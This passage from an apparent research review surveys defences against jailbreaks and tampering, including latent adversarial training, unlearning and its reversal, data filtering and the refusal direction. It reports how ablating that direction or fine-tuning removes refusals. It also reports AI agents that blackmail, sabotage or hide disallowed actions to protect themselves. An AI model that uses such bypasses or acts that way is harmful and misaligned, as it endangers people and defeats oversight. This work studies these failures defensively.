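The model is still trained to give the good answer $y$. Suppose it responds to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time, gibberish 6% of the time and a harmful answer 4% of the time. An untargeted adversary only has to make the refusal less likely, which it can do by making gibberish more likely, so training may mostly teach the model to avoid gibberish. A targeted adversary has to find a state in which the model would give the harmful answer. When compared directly, untargeted latent adversarial training (LAT) did about as well as targeted LAT against some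 jailbreaks and much worse against others.

Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from changing activations at several layers at once than at one. They settled on four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the size of the change at each. The adversary changes activations only on the prompt tokens, because the model and the adversary target different answers and share only the prompt.

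Training a model to refuse under attack could also make it refuse ordinary requests, so the objective needs a second part that protects normal performance. For Llama-2, Sheshadri and colleagues alternated LAT with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations. For Llama-3, they added a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's token probabilities on those conversations have moved from the original model's. The penalty generally worked better than alternating.

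### The 2024 jailbreak experiment

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open chat models that are now several generations old. Each training example combined a harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal. The baseline was refusal training, which makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The full method added adversarial changes to the embeddings and to layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The researchers then tested the models on plain harmful requests, five kinds of jailbreak, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

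These are the results for Llama-3-8B, where the trained versions are averages over three runs:

| | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests answered | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreak 1 succeeds | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Jailbreak 2 succeeds | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Jailbreak 3 succeeds | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Jailbreak 4 succeeds | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
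| Jailbreak 5 succeeds | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Average of the six | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| MMLU score | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Training compute | none | 1× | 9× |

Refusal training alone achieved most of the reduction, but it made the first jailbreak succeed more often than it had against the original model. The full method did not have this problem. LAT's main drawback was a 2.5-point drop on MMLU. The model almost never refused harmless requests, at least when they were written in the same style as the harmful ones.

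The Llama-3 comparison cannot isolate the effect of LAT, because the full method also included changes to the embeddings. The Llama-2 experiment included a version with only the embedding changes, and adding LAT to that version improved robustness on average for the same compute. Before any of this training, Llama-2-7B refused every plain harmful request, but one jailbreak succeeded 27.7% of the time.

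For Llama-2, the researchers also compared LAT with R2D2, an earlier defense that searches for adversarial text during training. LAT did as well or better on all measures but one. It needed nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. R2D2 therefore used over 700 times as many passes as LAT, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. LAT needs less compute because it searches over activations, where it can follow a gradient, instead of over sequences of tokens.

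The success rates may be too high, since the automated grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. Even so, Sheshadri and colleagues found prompts by hand that got harmful answers from the trained Llama-3 model, so a low average success rate over six attacks doesn't mean that a determined person will fail.

### Cheaper searches

The search still takes most of the computation in LAT, about two-thirds with eight steps per round, according to He, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They reduced the computation in two ways for language models that work as classifiers, such as content filters.

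Their first change leaves the original weights alone and trains only a small edit to the activations at one layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The rows of $R$ are a few perpendicular directions of length 1. The edit replaces the part of the activation $h$ along these directions with $Wh + b$, which is computed from the whole activation. For example, let $h = (5, 2)$, let $R$ pick out the first coordinate, and let $W = (0, 0.5)$ and $b = 0$. The edit replaces the 5 with half of the second coordinate, which gives (1, 2). If $W$ and $b$ were zero, the edit would be plain ablation. So this version of LAT is partly a removal method, and training under attack determines what it removes and what it puts in its place.

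Applying the edit to the last token alone did not protect the classifier, even though a classifier's verdict is computed from that token. In the next layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to the last one, so changes to the earlier tokens still affect the verdict. He et al. prove a lower bound on this leakage. Applying one shared edit to a stretch of tokens at the end of the input worked much better, as long as the edit was made in an early or middle layer.

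Second, they run the search on a smaller copy of the model. The copy omits a quarter of the neurons in the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process each token separately) and keeps those that affect the loss most. The adversary finds a damaging change on the copy, and the full model then trains against it. This cuts the computation per step by about 20%.

Together, the two changes cut it by 29.6% on average and train only 0.0118% as many parameters as the full model has. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that would be just under a million. He and colleagues describe the loss of robustness as moderate. The saving is small compared with the saving from moving the search into the activations. Classifiers are also an easier case than chat models, which have to produce a whole answer.

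### Training activations to match

Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried training on activations without an adversary in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They used pairs of prompts. One prompt is clean, such as a question about 2 + 2, and the other wraps the same question in a misleading cue, such as a remark that a math expert usually picks the wrong answer. If the model handles the clean prompt well, its response to that prompt can serve as the training target for the wrapped one.

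The first experiment tested whether matching activations would help. It replaced Gemma 2 2B's activations on a wrapped prompt with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy (agreeing with a wrong suggestion) 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing activations at only one layer gave 65%.

Activation consistency training teaches the model to produce these activations by itself. Its loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, averaged over layers $l$ and token positions $t$:

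$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\, \big\| h_{t,l}(\text{wrapped}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{clean}) \big\|^2$$

Here $h^0$ comes from the model before training, so the target stays fixed. The average covers only the shared tokens at the end of both prompts, because training on all positions made the model's behavior diverge. The researchers compared this method with output matching, which trains the model to give its clean answer to the wrapped prompt.

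Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally. On jailbreaks, the output method was much stronger but caused more over-refusal. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Training | Jailbreaks succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Match activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Match outputs | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

The figures for harmless requests are less certain, since they come from only 191 prompts, all chosen because they look harmful. Combining the methods added nothing, possibly because the researchers gave the activation loss very little weight.

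The two methods changed the model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, matching outputs moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while matching activations barely changed the loss on outputs. The model trained on outputs evidently still represented the cue but had learned to give the same answer anyway. Training under activation aims for the same result, and here the misleading prompt supplied the unwanted state. Matching activations is closer to removal, because it trains the model to process the prompt as if the cue were absent. In one of the few comparisons of the two approaches on the same model and data, it protected less against jailbreaks but also harmed helpfulness less.

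Consistency training also depends on how the model behaves on clean prompts. Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts that the model already handled safely, because training on the others could make it consistently unsafe.

### What the search covers

The main argument for LAT is that developers don't need to find the inputs that make a model fail. They cannot try every prompt, and a model can fail on prompts unlike any they thought of. Many different prompts may cause harm through similar internal states, so a search over activations might reach those states without finding any of the prompts. Casper and colleagues argue that this is possible because a network turns its inputs into a more compressed and abstract form. The jailbreak results support the argument, since the Llama models became more resistant to jailbreaks after training with only plain harmful requests and changes to their activations.

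Targeted LAT has only part of this advantage. It needs no jailbreak prompts, but it needs examples of harmful answers, so someone has to know what the failure looks like. Untargeted LAT needs only good answers, but it was weaker than targeted LAT against some jailbreaks.

The same freedom creates LAT's main weakness. Casper and colleagues point out that real inputs cannot produce every possible activation. They see this as useful because the search can reach beyond the inputs that developers know about. But the adversary may also find states that never occur in use, in which case the model learns to resist artificial disruptions. Keeping activations within their usual range reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, because individually ordinary values can still form an unusual combination.

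A natural state can differ from a searched one in other ways too. Pressure from repeated failure, for instance, builds up over many tokens, including ones the model wrote, and comes with text that gives the model reasons to cheat. LAT as Sheshadri and colleagues ran it perturbs activations only at the prompt tokens, so a model could learn to recover from that perturbation and still misbehave under pressure that builds gradually. A developer who knows which state matters can switch it on directly, which makes the training more realistic but narrows its coverage. Some defenses do this by ablating the refusal direction and training the model to refuse anyway.

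Training gives little assurance about changes larger than the size limit $\epsilon$, and a search of only a few gradient steps may miss the worst change within that limit. A larger $\epsilon$ covers more states but makes it harder to preserve normal behavior, so developers choose it by trying several values. Casper and colleagues also found settings in which LAT strengthened a backdoor they had planted in a language model, so robustness to the changes used in training does not guarantee robustness to others.

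### Teaching reasons and character

Developers can also try to keep a model behaving well under pressure without intervening on its activations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can protect itself or its goal by acting unethically. The agent might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of trials.

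The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that encouraged the model to think about ethics and openness, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant's actions in these transcripts were just as acceptable as before, but it more often explained why it took them. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

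A very different dataset of only 3 million tokens worked equally well. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant itself is never tempted. The quality of the advice was crucial. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

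Training on the advice data also gave better results on a broader automated audit, which covered situations unlike the training scenarios. Training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misalignment on held-out audit measures, so it can stop the test from detecting a problem that the model still has.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. In one experiment, this lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories describe a character's thoughts and feelings, including how it stays calm in difficult conversations. They therefore show good conduct under pressure without putting the model itself under pressure.

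One of their variants comes closer to training under activation. It places an instruction to stop at nothing in pursuit of one's goals before well-behaved answers. The instruction makes bad behavior more likely, and the researchers report that training on good answers after it lowered misalignment further. Irpan and colleagues describe a similar process for their output method, in which the model writes answers under a prompt that encourages good behavior and is then trained on them under a prompt that encourages bad behavior. In both cases ordinary text switches the state on, so there is less reason to worry that the state is artificial. But someone has to write that text, which brings back the need to anticipate what might go wrong.

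Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, gave a more pessimistic account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Lindsey cites recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems used cyber exploits against real people and systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions.

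Earlier results showed signs of this problem. In one test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. Good character seems to depend partly on the model playing a particular role, so it may weaken when the model leaves that role.

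OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also gives reason for caution. It reports on training a model with documents that depict aligned or misaligned AI, before the final stages of training. Misaligned documents made behavior worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the kind of document made no substantial difference. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefit of their documents survived reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. But their reinforcement learning tasks rewarded harmlessness, which would be expected to preserve good behavior. Training for reasoning does less to preserve it, which may explain much of the disagreement.

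Still, training on behavior sometimes generalizes well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with long conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Public benchmarks already measure these problems well, but the failures that worry Lindsey include some that developers discover only after a model has acted.

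Teaching a model reasons for good behavior may help it behave well in new situations, while LAT covers a range of internal states in the situations it trains on. Kutasov and colleagues measured behavior, so their results don't show whether the state behind the blackmail weakened or stayed active without leading to blackmail. Reading the model's explanations will not settle this either, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

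The two methods could also be combined. Sheshadri and colleagues trained towards refusals from a model they had simply told to refuse. Those refusals resemble the transcripts that lowered misalignment only from 22% to 15%. Training towards answers that explain the refusal might make LAT generalize better, but this is a guess based on experiments with a different kind of failure.

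## Does unlearning delete knowledge, and can either kind of change be undone?

If a change to a model can be undone, the developer can withdraw an intervention that backfires. But an outsider may also be able to restore a capability that the developer meant to remove.

Runtime steering is the easiest to reverse in both senses because it leaves the weights unchanged. Unlearning, refusal training and LAT change the weights, so undoing them means going back to a saved copy and losing any later training. That copy still contains whatever the developer wanted to remove, so it also needs protection from theft.

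Developers lose this option once they publish the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report that nobody can roll back every copy of a publicly downloadable model. Outsiders can also change a model's weights if someone leaks them, or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

| Intervention | Can the developer withdraw it? | Can an outsider with the weights undo it? |
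|---|---|---|
| Runtime steering or capping | At once | Yes, by leaving it out |
| Unlearning | By reloading a saved copy | Usually, with a little further training |
| Refusal training, with or without LAT | By reloading a saved copy | Usually, with a little further training |
| Filtering the pretraining data | Only by teaching the material or pretraining again | Only by teaching the material |

### Is the knowledge still in the weights?

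Retraining a model on the material it was meant to forget may teach it the answers again, so this isn't a clean test of whether the knowledge survived. Deeb and Roger (2024) found a way to avoid this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

They define deletion by what the weights reveal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U$ the unlearning method. The method deletes the answer only if

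$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization, for example, dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, a model that had really lost this fact should end up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. Retraining can make the model willing to answer this kind of question again, but the retraining data contains no information about the test answers. Any knowledge of those answers that the model shows must therefore have survived in the weights.

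The study defines the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, including RMU, which scrambles activations on chosen subjects. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. If the original model scored 70%, the unlearned one would score at least 62%. A model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which in that case would be a recovery rate of about 36%.

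Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still restored much of the forgotten knowledge. They also checked that their test can detect deliberately hidden knowledge. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the knowledge had to remain intact. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

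The exception was a model that had learned invented birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, where two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model never trained on the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so retraining recovered almost nothing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, tests on invented facts make unlearning look better than it is, and unwanted behavior from recent fine-tuning might be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. But this evidence comes from one dataset, and a failed recovery doesn't prove deletion. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, where retraining on other facts would not reach it.

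### How little it takes to restore it

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. They measured each model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology before and after a range of attacks, some of which changed the model's weights or activations. These are the results for five of the methods:

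| Method | Hazardous biology score | Score after the most effective tampering | Conversation quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 65% | 7.1 |
| Tampering attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

No fine-tuning run lasted more than 16 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by over 25 percentage points.

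The results also matter for models that outsiders can only prompt. On 64 of the 65 models that Che and colleagues tested, fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt-based attacks. It also did at least as well on 60 models when the UK AI Security Institute contributed private attacks that most of the team had not seen. A relearning test therefore gives a cautious estimate of how much knowledge undiscovered prompts might extract.

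For some methods, that estimate may be too cautious. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, attacked unlearned models without changing their weights. Two versions of Llama-3-8B at first showed similarly little knowledge of hazardous biology, scoring 25% after RMU and 26% after a method called simNPO. The most effective attack raised the RMU model's score only to 28%, but raised the simNPO model's to 60%. However, the RMU model had also lost a third of its general knowledge score, so its resistance may come partly from general damage. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require knowledge to be hard enough to reach. That could be adequate for a hosted model, but it is hard to confirm because someone may still find a better attack.

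Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested for hidden knowledge in image classifiers. They applied 12 unlearning methods to make a classifier forget one class of image, then restored that class's features in an intermediate layer by copying them from the original classifier. On both datasets, for eight of the 12 methods, restoring the features at at least one layer let the classifier recognize the forgotten class more than 80% of the time. One of the eight was retraining the pretrained network on data without that class. Only a method that reset whole layers stayed at 0% throughout.

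This result is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than Deeb and Roger's, because the copied features came from the original model and the researchers amplified them tenfold. Later layers can still turn those features into the right answer, but the unlearned model might not produce the features by itself.

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to mid-2026 and found no method that makes a language model equivalent to one never trained on the unwanted data.

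### Why relearning is so fast

Unlearning usually starts from a network that contains the knowledge and adjusts it until its outputs change. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether this starting point matters even when the outputs become ideal. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. The English-only model gives the outputs that perfect unlearning of Korean would produce.

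They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until almost no difference remained. They also trained a new, randomly initialized network to copy the same outputs. When they taught Korean to all three, the former bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The two copies had the same training target and behaved almost identically, so the difference in their learning speed must come from the weights they started with. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division.

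Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They split a model's activations on the unwanted text into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and most of the change from unlearning. Relearning reverses the change along these components, often by more than 90%, while changes along minor components are more likely to last.

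Under a simplifying assumption that the network responds linearly to small weight changes, they derive how much of the change along component $k$ disappears after $T$ steps of relearning:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a positive constant. If $cT = 1$, a component with variance 3 recovers by 95%, and one with variance 0.03 by only 3%. Dominant components represent what texts on a subject have in common, so almost any text on the subject pushes them back in the same direction. This explains how retraining on some facts can bring back others.

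The shape of the loss may also make unlearning easier to reverse. Unlearning can leave the weights in a sharp minimum, where the unlearning objective is satisfied but a small step in some directions undoes it. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is meant to prevent this by finding weights that can change slightly without changing the model's behavior. Lee and colleagues found that longer relearning still reversed unlearning done with SAM. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, SAM helped inconsistently and often reduced the model's general performance. Sharpness therefore probably matters less than the surviving representations.

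### Training against relearning

Since relearning is the threat, developers can try to train against it directly. Deeb and Roger write the goal as a contest between an unlearning method $U$ and an attacker:

$$U^* = \arg\min_U \; \max_{\text{attack}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{accuracy on the test facts after the attack}\big]$$

TAR follows this min-max approach. It resembles LAT, but its adversary fine-tunes the weights instead of changing the activations. In Che and colleagues' comparison, it was the only method that largely withstood fine-tuning, and just one of nine attacks raised its score by more than 10 points. But the resulting models could barely write fluently, with a conversation score of 1.2, so their resistance is of little use. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate to run.

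Representation noising, which adds noise to the activations that carry the unwanted material, keeps the model fluent but protects it less. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model protected this way, it reached the same accuracy as the retrained original. They had to search more widely for settings that worked, so this defense may make an attack somewhat harder.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether adding LAT to unlearning slows relearning. They unlearned with RMU and with gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the unwanted text, then briefly retrained each model on a very small sample of that text. Relearning closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without LAT, and 59.9% with it.

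This improvement is modest and somewhat uncertain. After relearning, the biology score was 50.3% for RMU and 43.0% for RMU with LAT, but the standard errors over three runs were 5.8 and 7.4 points. Che and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found the opposite with stronger attacks and a different model. By the figures in the table above, tampering closed about 70% of the gap for RMU and 84% for RMU with LAT. LAT may help against light relearning but not against stronger attacks, because it trains against limited changes to activations, and fine-tuning can change the weights in ways this training didn't cover.

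Xiao and colleagues' explanation suggests a different fix, which is to make the changes along minor components. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the average direction and the top few components from each activation before it computes the unlearning loss:

$$P_\perp(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k \rangle\, v_k$$

The loss should then push less along the dominant components. In a test using Deeb and Roger's split between retraining facts and test facts, MCU by itself hardly helped. After relearning, an RMU model scored 54.6% on hazardous cybersecurity questions and an RMU model with MCU scored 53.9%, compared with 57.6% for the original model.

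Combining MCU with an earlier method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), worked much better. CIR removes dominant components from the weight updates instead of from the loss. These results use a third unlearning loss that makes the outputs of the model's MLP blocks perpendicular to what they were before:

| Hazardous knowledge score | Cybersecurity, before relearning | Cybersecurity, after | Biology, before relearning | Biology, after |
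|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| Unlearning loss alone | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

Most of the gain comes from CIR. Xiao and colleagues emphasize that MCU cuts the rise in score during relearning from 17.0 to 5.7 points on the cybersecurity questions. About half of that reduction comes from the MCU model's higher starting score, so the final scores are a better guide.

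Still, the final scores on the biology questions are close to guessing, and the models kept nearly all of their general knowledge. Removing randomly chosen directions instead of the dominant ones left the cybersecurity score at 37.6% after relearning, which supports the explanation. Of the methods here that edit a finished model, this combination has the best results. But under the researchers' formula, minor components also recover if relearning continues long enough. They argue that recovery would remain unreliable because the attacker's updates along these components mostly cancel out, but their tests cover only a limited amount of retraining.

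### Copying the good behavior into a fresh network

If unlearning leaves knowledge in a model's weights, a developer can train a new network to replace the model. Lee and colleagues first unlearn the unwanted skill with a standard method, then train a randomly initialized network to copy the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. Because the new network learns only from those outputs, any knowledge hidden in the old weights is unlikely to transfer. Distillation made relearning much slower for all three unlearning methods they tried, and in some cases nearly as slow as in a model never trained on the unwanted data.

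Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so they also developed a partial version called UNDO. It shrinks the unlearned model's weights and adds random noise $N$ before distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the weights unchanged, while $\alpha = \beta = 1$ replaces them entirely with noise. At $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 2 with a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.83. A larger $\alpha$ erases more of the knowledge that unlearning had hidden, but the network then needs more training to recover its useful skills. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

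Those figures come from small models and artificial targets, such as forgetting Korean. When UNDO was used to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, it slowed relearning but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88 points, and other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues think they trained that model too little, since they distilled it on only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining used. Developers already distill large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so they could apply unlearning to the large model first at little extra cost.

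### Never learning the material

Filtering the pretraining data avoids the need to delete anything. O'Brien and colleagues used keywords to find documents that might concern hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed every document with enough of these keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed some of those documents first. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

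The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the hazardous topics. This was more than ten times what the best methods for already trained models withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that appears in its prompt, for example through a search tool. Representation rerouting helped against this, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with filtering. None of their defenses withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied it with documents.

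Filtering also depends on finding the right documents. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are actually hazardous, so a developer who uses it also discards much harmless biology text. *Beyond Data Filtering* considers an alternative in which training concentrates the unwanted knowledge in particular weights, so that the developer can delete those weights later.

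Other experiments found a smaller advantage for filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured how much retraining a model needed to match an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model whose training data had been filtered by document needed 1.5 times as many tokens as one that had undergone RMU, and a model whose data had been filtered by token needed 13 times as many. Filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size.

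*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Its filtered model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did. That is far fewer than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two papers measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions about the subject.

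After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the documents that the filter had removed. This made the knowledge harder to acquire. The largest model needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining multiplied the number of tokens needed by only 1.47. The benefit of suppression during pretraining grew with model size, from about threefold in a model with 113 million parameters. The attack still requires little data, since 2 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data.

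Filtering material out of the training data also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a filtered model turns out to be useless to vaccine researchers, the developer has no earlier copy that knows the missing biology and must teach it to the model. An unlearned model is easier to repair because it can regain the material with less training, which also makes it easier to attack.

### Do trained refusals last any longer?

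Refusal training doesn't try to delete knowledge, so it fails if further training makes the model willing to answer again. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, compared it directly with unlearning. They started from Zephyr-7B, which answered 64.4% of hazardous biology questions correctly. One version had undergone RMU, and another had undergone negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes unwanted answers less likely. A third had learned to prefer a refusal to a hazardous answer. The researchers then gave each a small amount of further training on text that did not contain the hazardous knowledge:

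| Method | Before further training | After further training | Share of the lost score regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Because a model might refuse to answer, the researchers scored the answer to which it assigned the highest probability. Refusal training was slightly harder to undo than RMU and slightly easier than NPO, but training on more harmless text fully restored the hazardous knowledge in all three cases. The early differences may not mean much, because NPO and refusal training had lowered the model's general knowledge score by 6 to 8 points, which could account for part of what those models failed to regain at first.

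The methods differed more when Łucki and colleagues changed only the activations. This brought the RMU model back to 64.7%, slightly above the original, but the refusal-trained model only to 50.7%. In this test, the trained behavior was harder to undo than the scrambled representation. RMU did better when answers were read from the intermediate layers. Those answers were correct little more often than chance, compared with about half the time for the refusal-trained model. So knowledge that is hard to read from a model's activations can still be easy to restore from its weights.

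Training under activation does not seem to make refusals permanent. Che and colleagues tested eight versions of Llama-3-8B that had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and all were vulnerable to tampering. The eight included the LAT models from Sheshadri and colleagues and one model with representation rerouting. Resistance to a strong internal state does not necessarily carry over to fine-tuning. In the earlier example of the coding agent, training lowered the weight on pressure in the cheating rule, and further training can raise it again.

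Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, since harmless text was enough to undo them in Łucki and colleagues' experiment. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions may not notice that the model now refuses less reliably. If the developer hosts the model, it can retest each fine-tuned version before anyone uses it, but it can't do this for copies made from published weights.

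## Which approach protects refusal better under attack?

An attacker can delete a model's refusal signal, so several defenses train the model to refuse without it. Their developers report large gains, but the broadest comparison so far found smaller, less reliable ones. INSEP, which did best in that comparison, combines both approaches by removing most of the signal that attackers look for and training the model to keep refusing without it.

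### What the refusal direction controls

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they computed a direction by taking the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Ablating this direction largely ended refusal, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

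Ablation changed little else. For the largest model in each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, science and math moved by at most 1.5 points. Scores on a truthfulness test fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, possibly because it covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what these models refuse to discuss.

In some models, safety instructions in the prompt also supported refusal. An ablated Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with its default safety instructions and 79.9% without them. Qwen 7B showed no such benefit from its much shorter default prompt. Arditi and colleagues also caution that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that the direction may represent something like harm or danger.

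Jailbreak prompts seem to act on the same direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues examined four kinds of jailbreak on three models in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024). Successful jailbreaks shifted the activations along this direction, away from refusal. When the researchers reset the component along this direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. If this holds generally, a model that can refuse without the direction should also resist many jailbreak prompts.

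### One direction or several?

Two later papers dispute the idea of a single refusal direction but don't fully agree with each other. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, point out that *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* treats its directions as distinct mechanisms, while *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that steering along any of its directions gives nearly the same tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. If the latter is right, the choice of direction affects how a model refuses more than whether it refuses.

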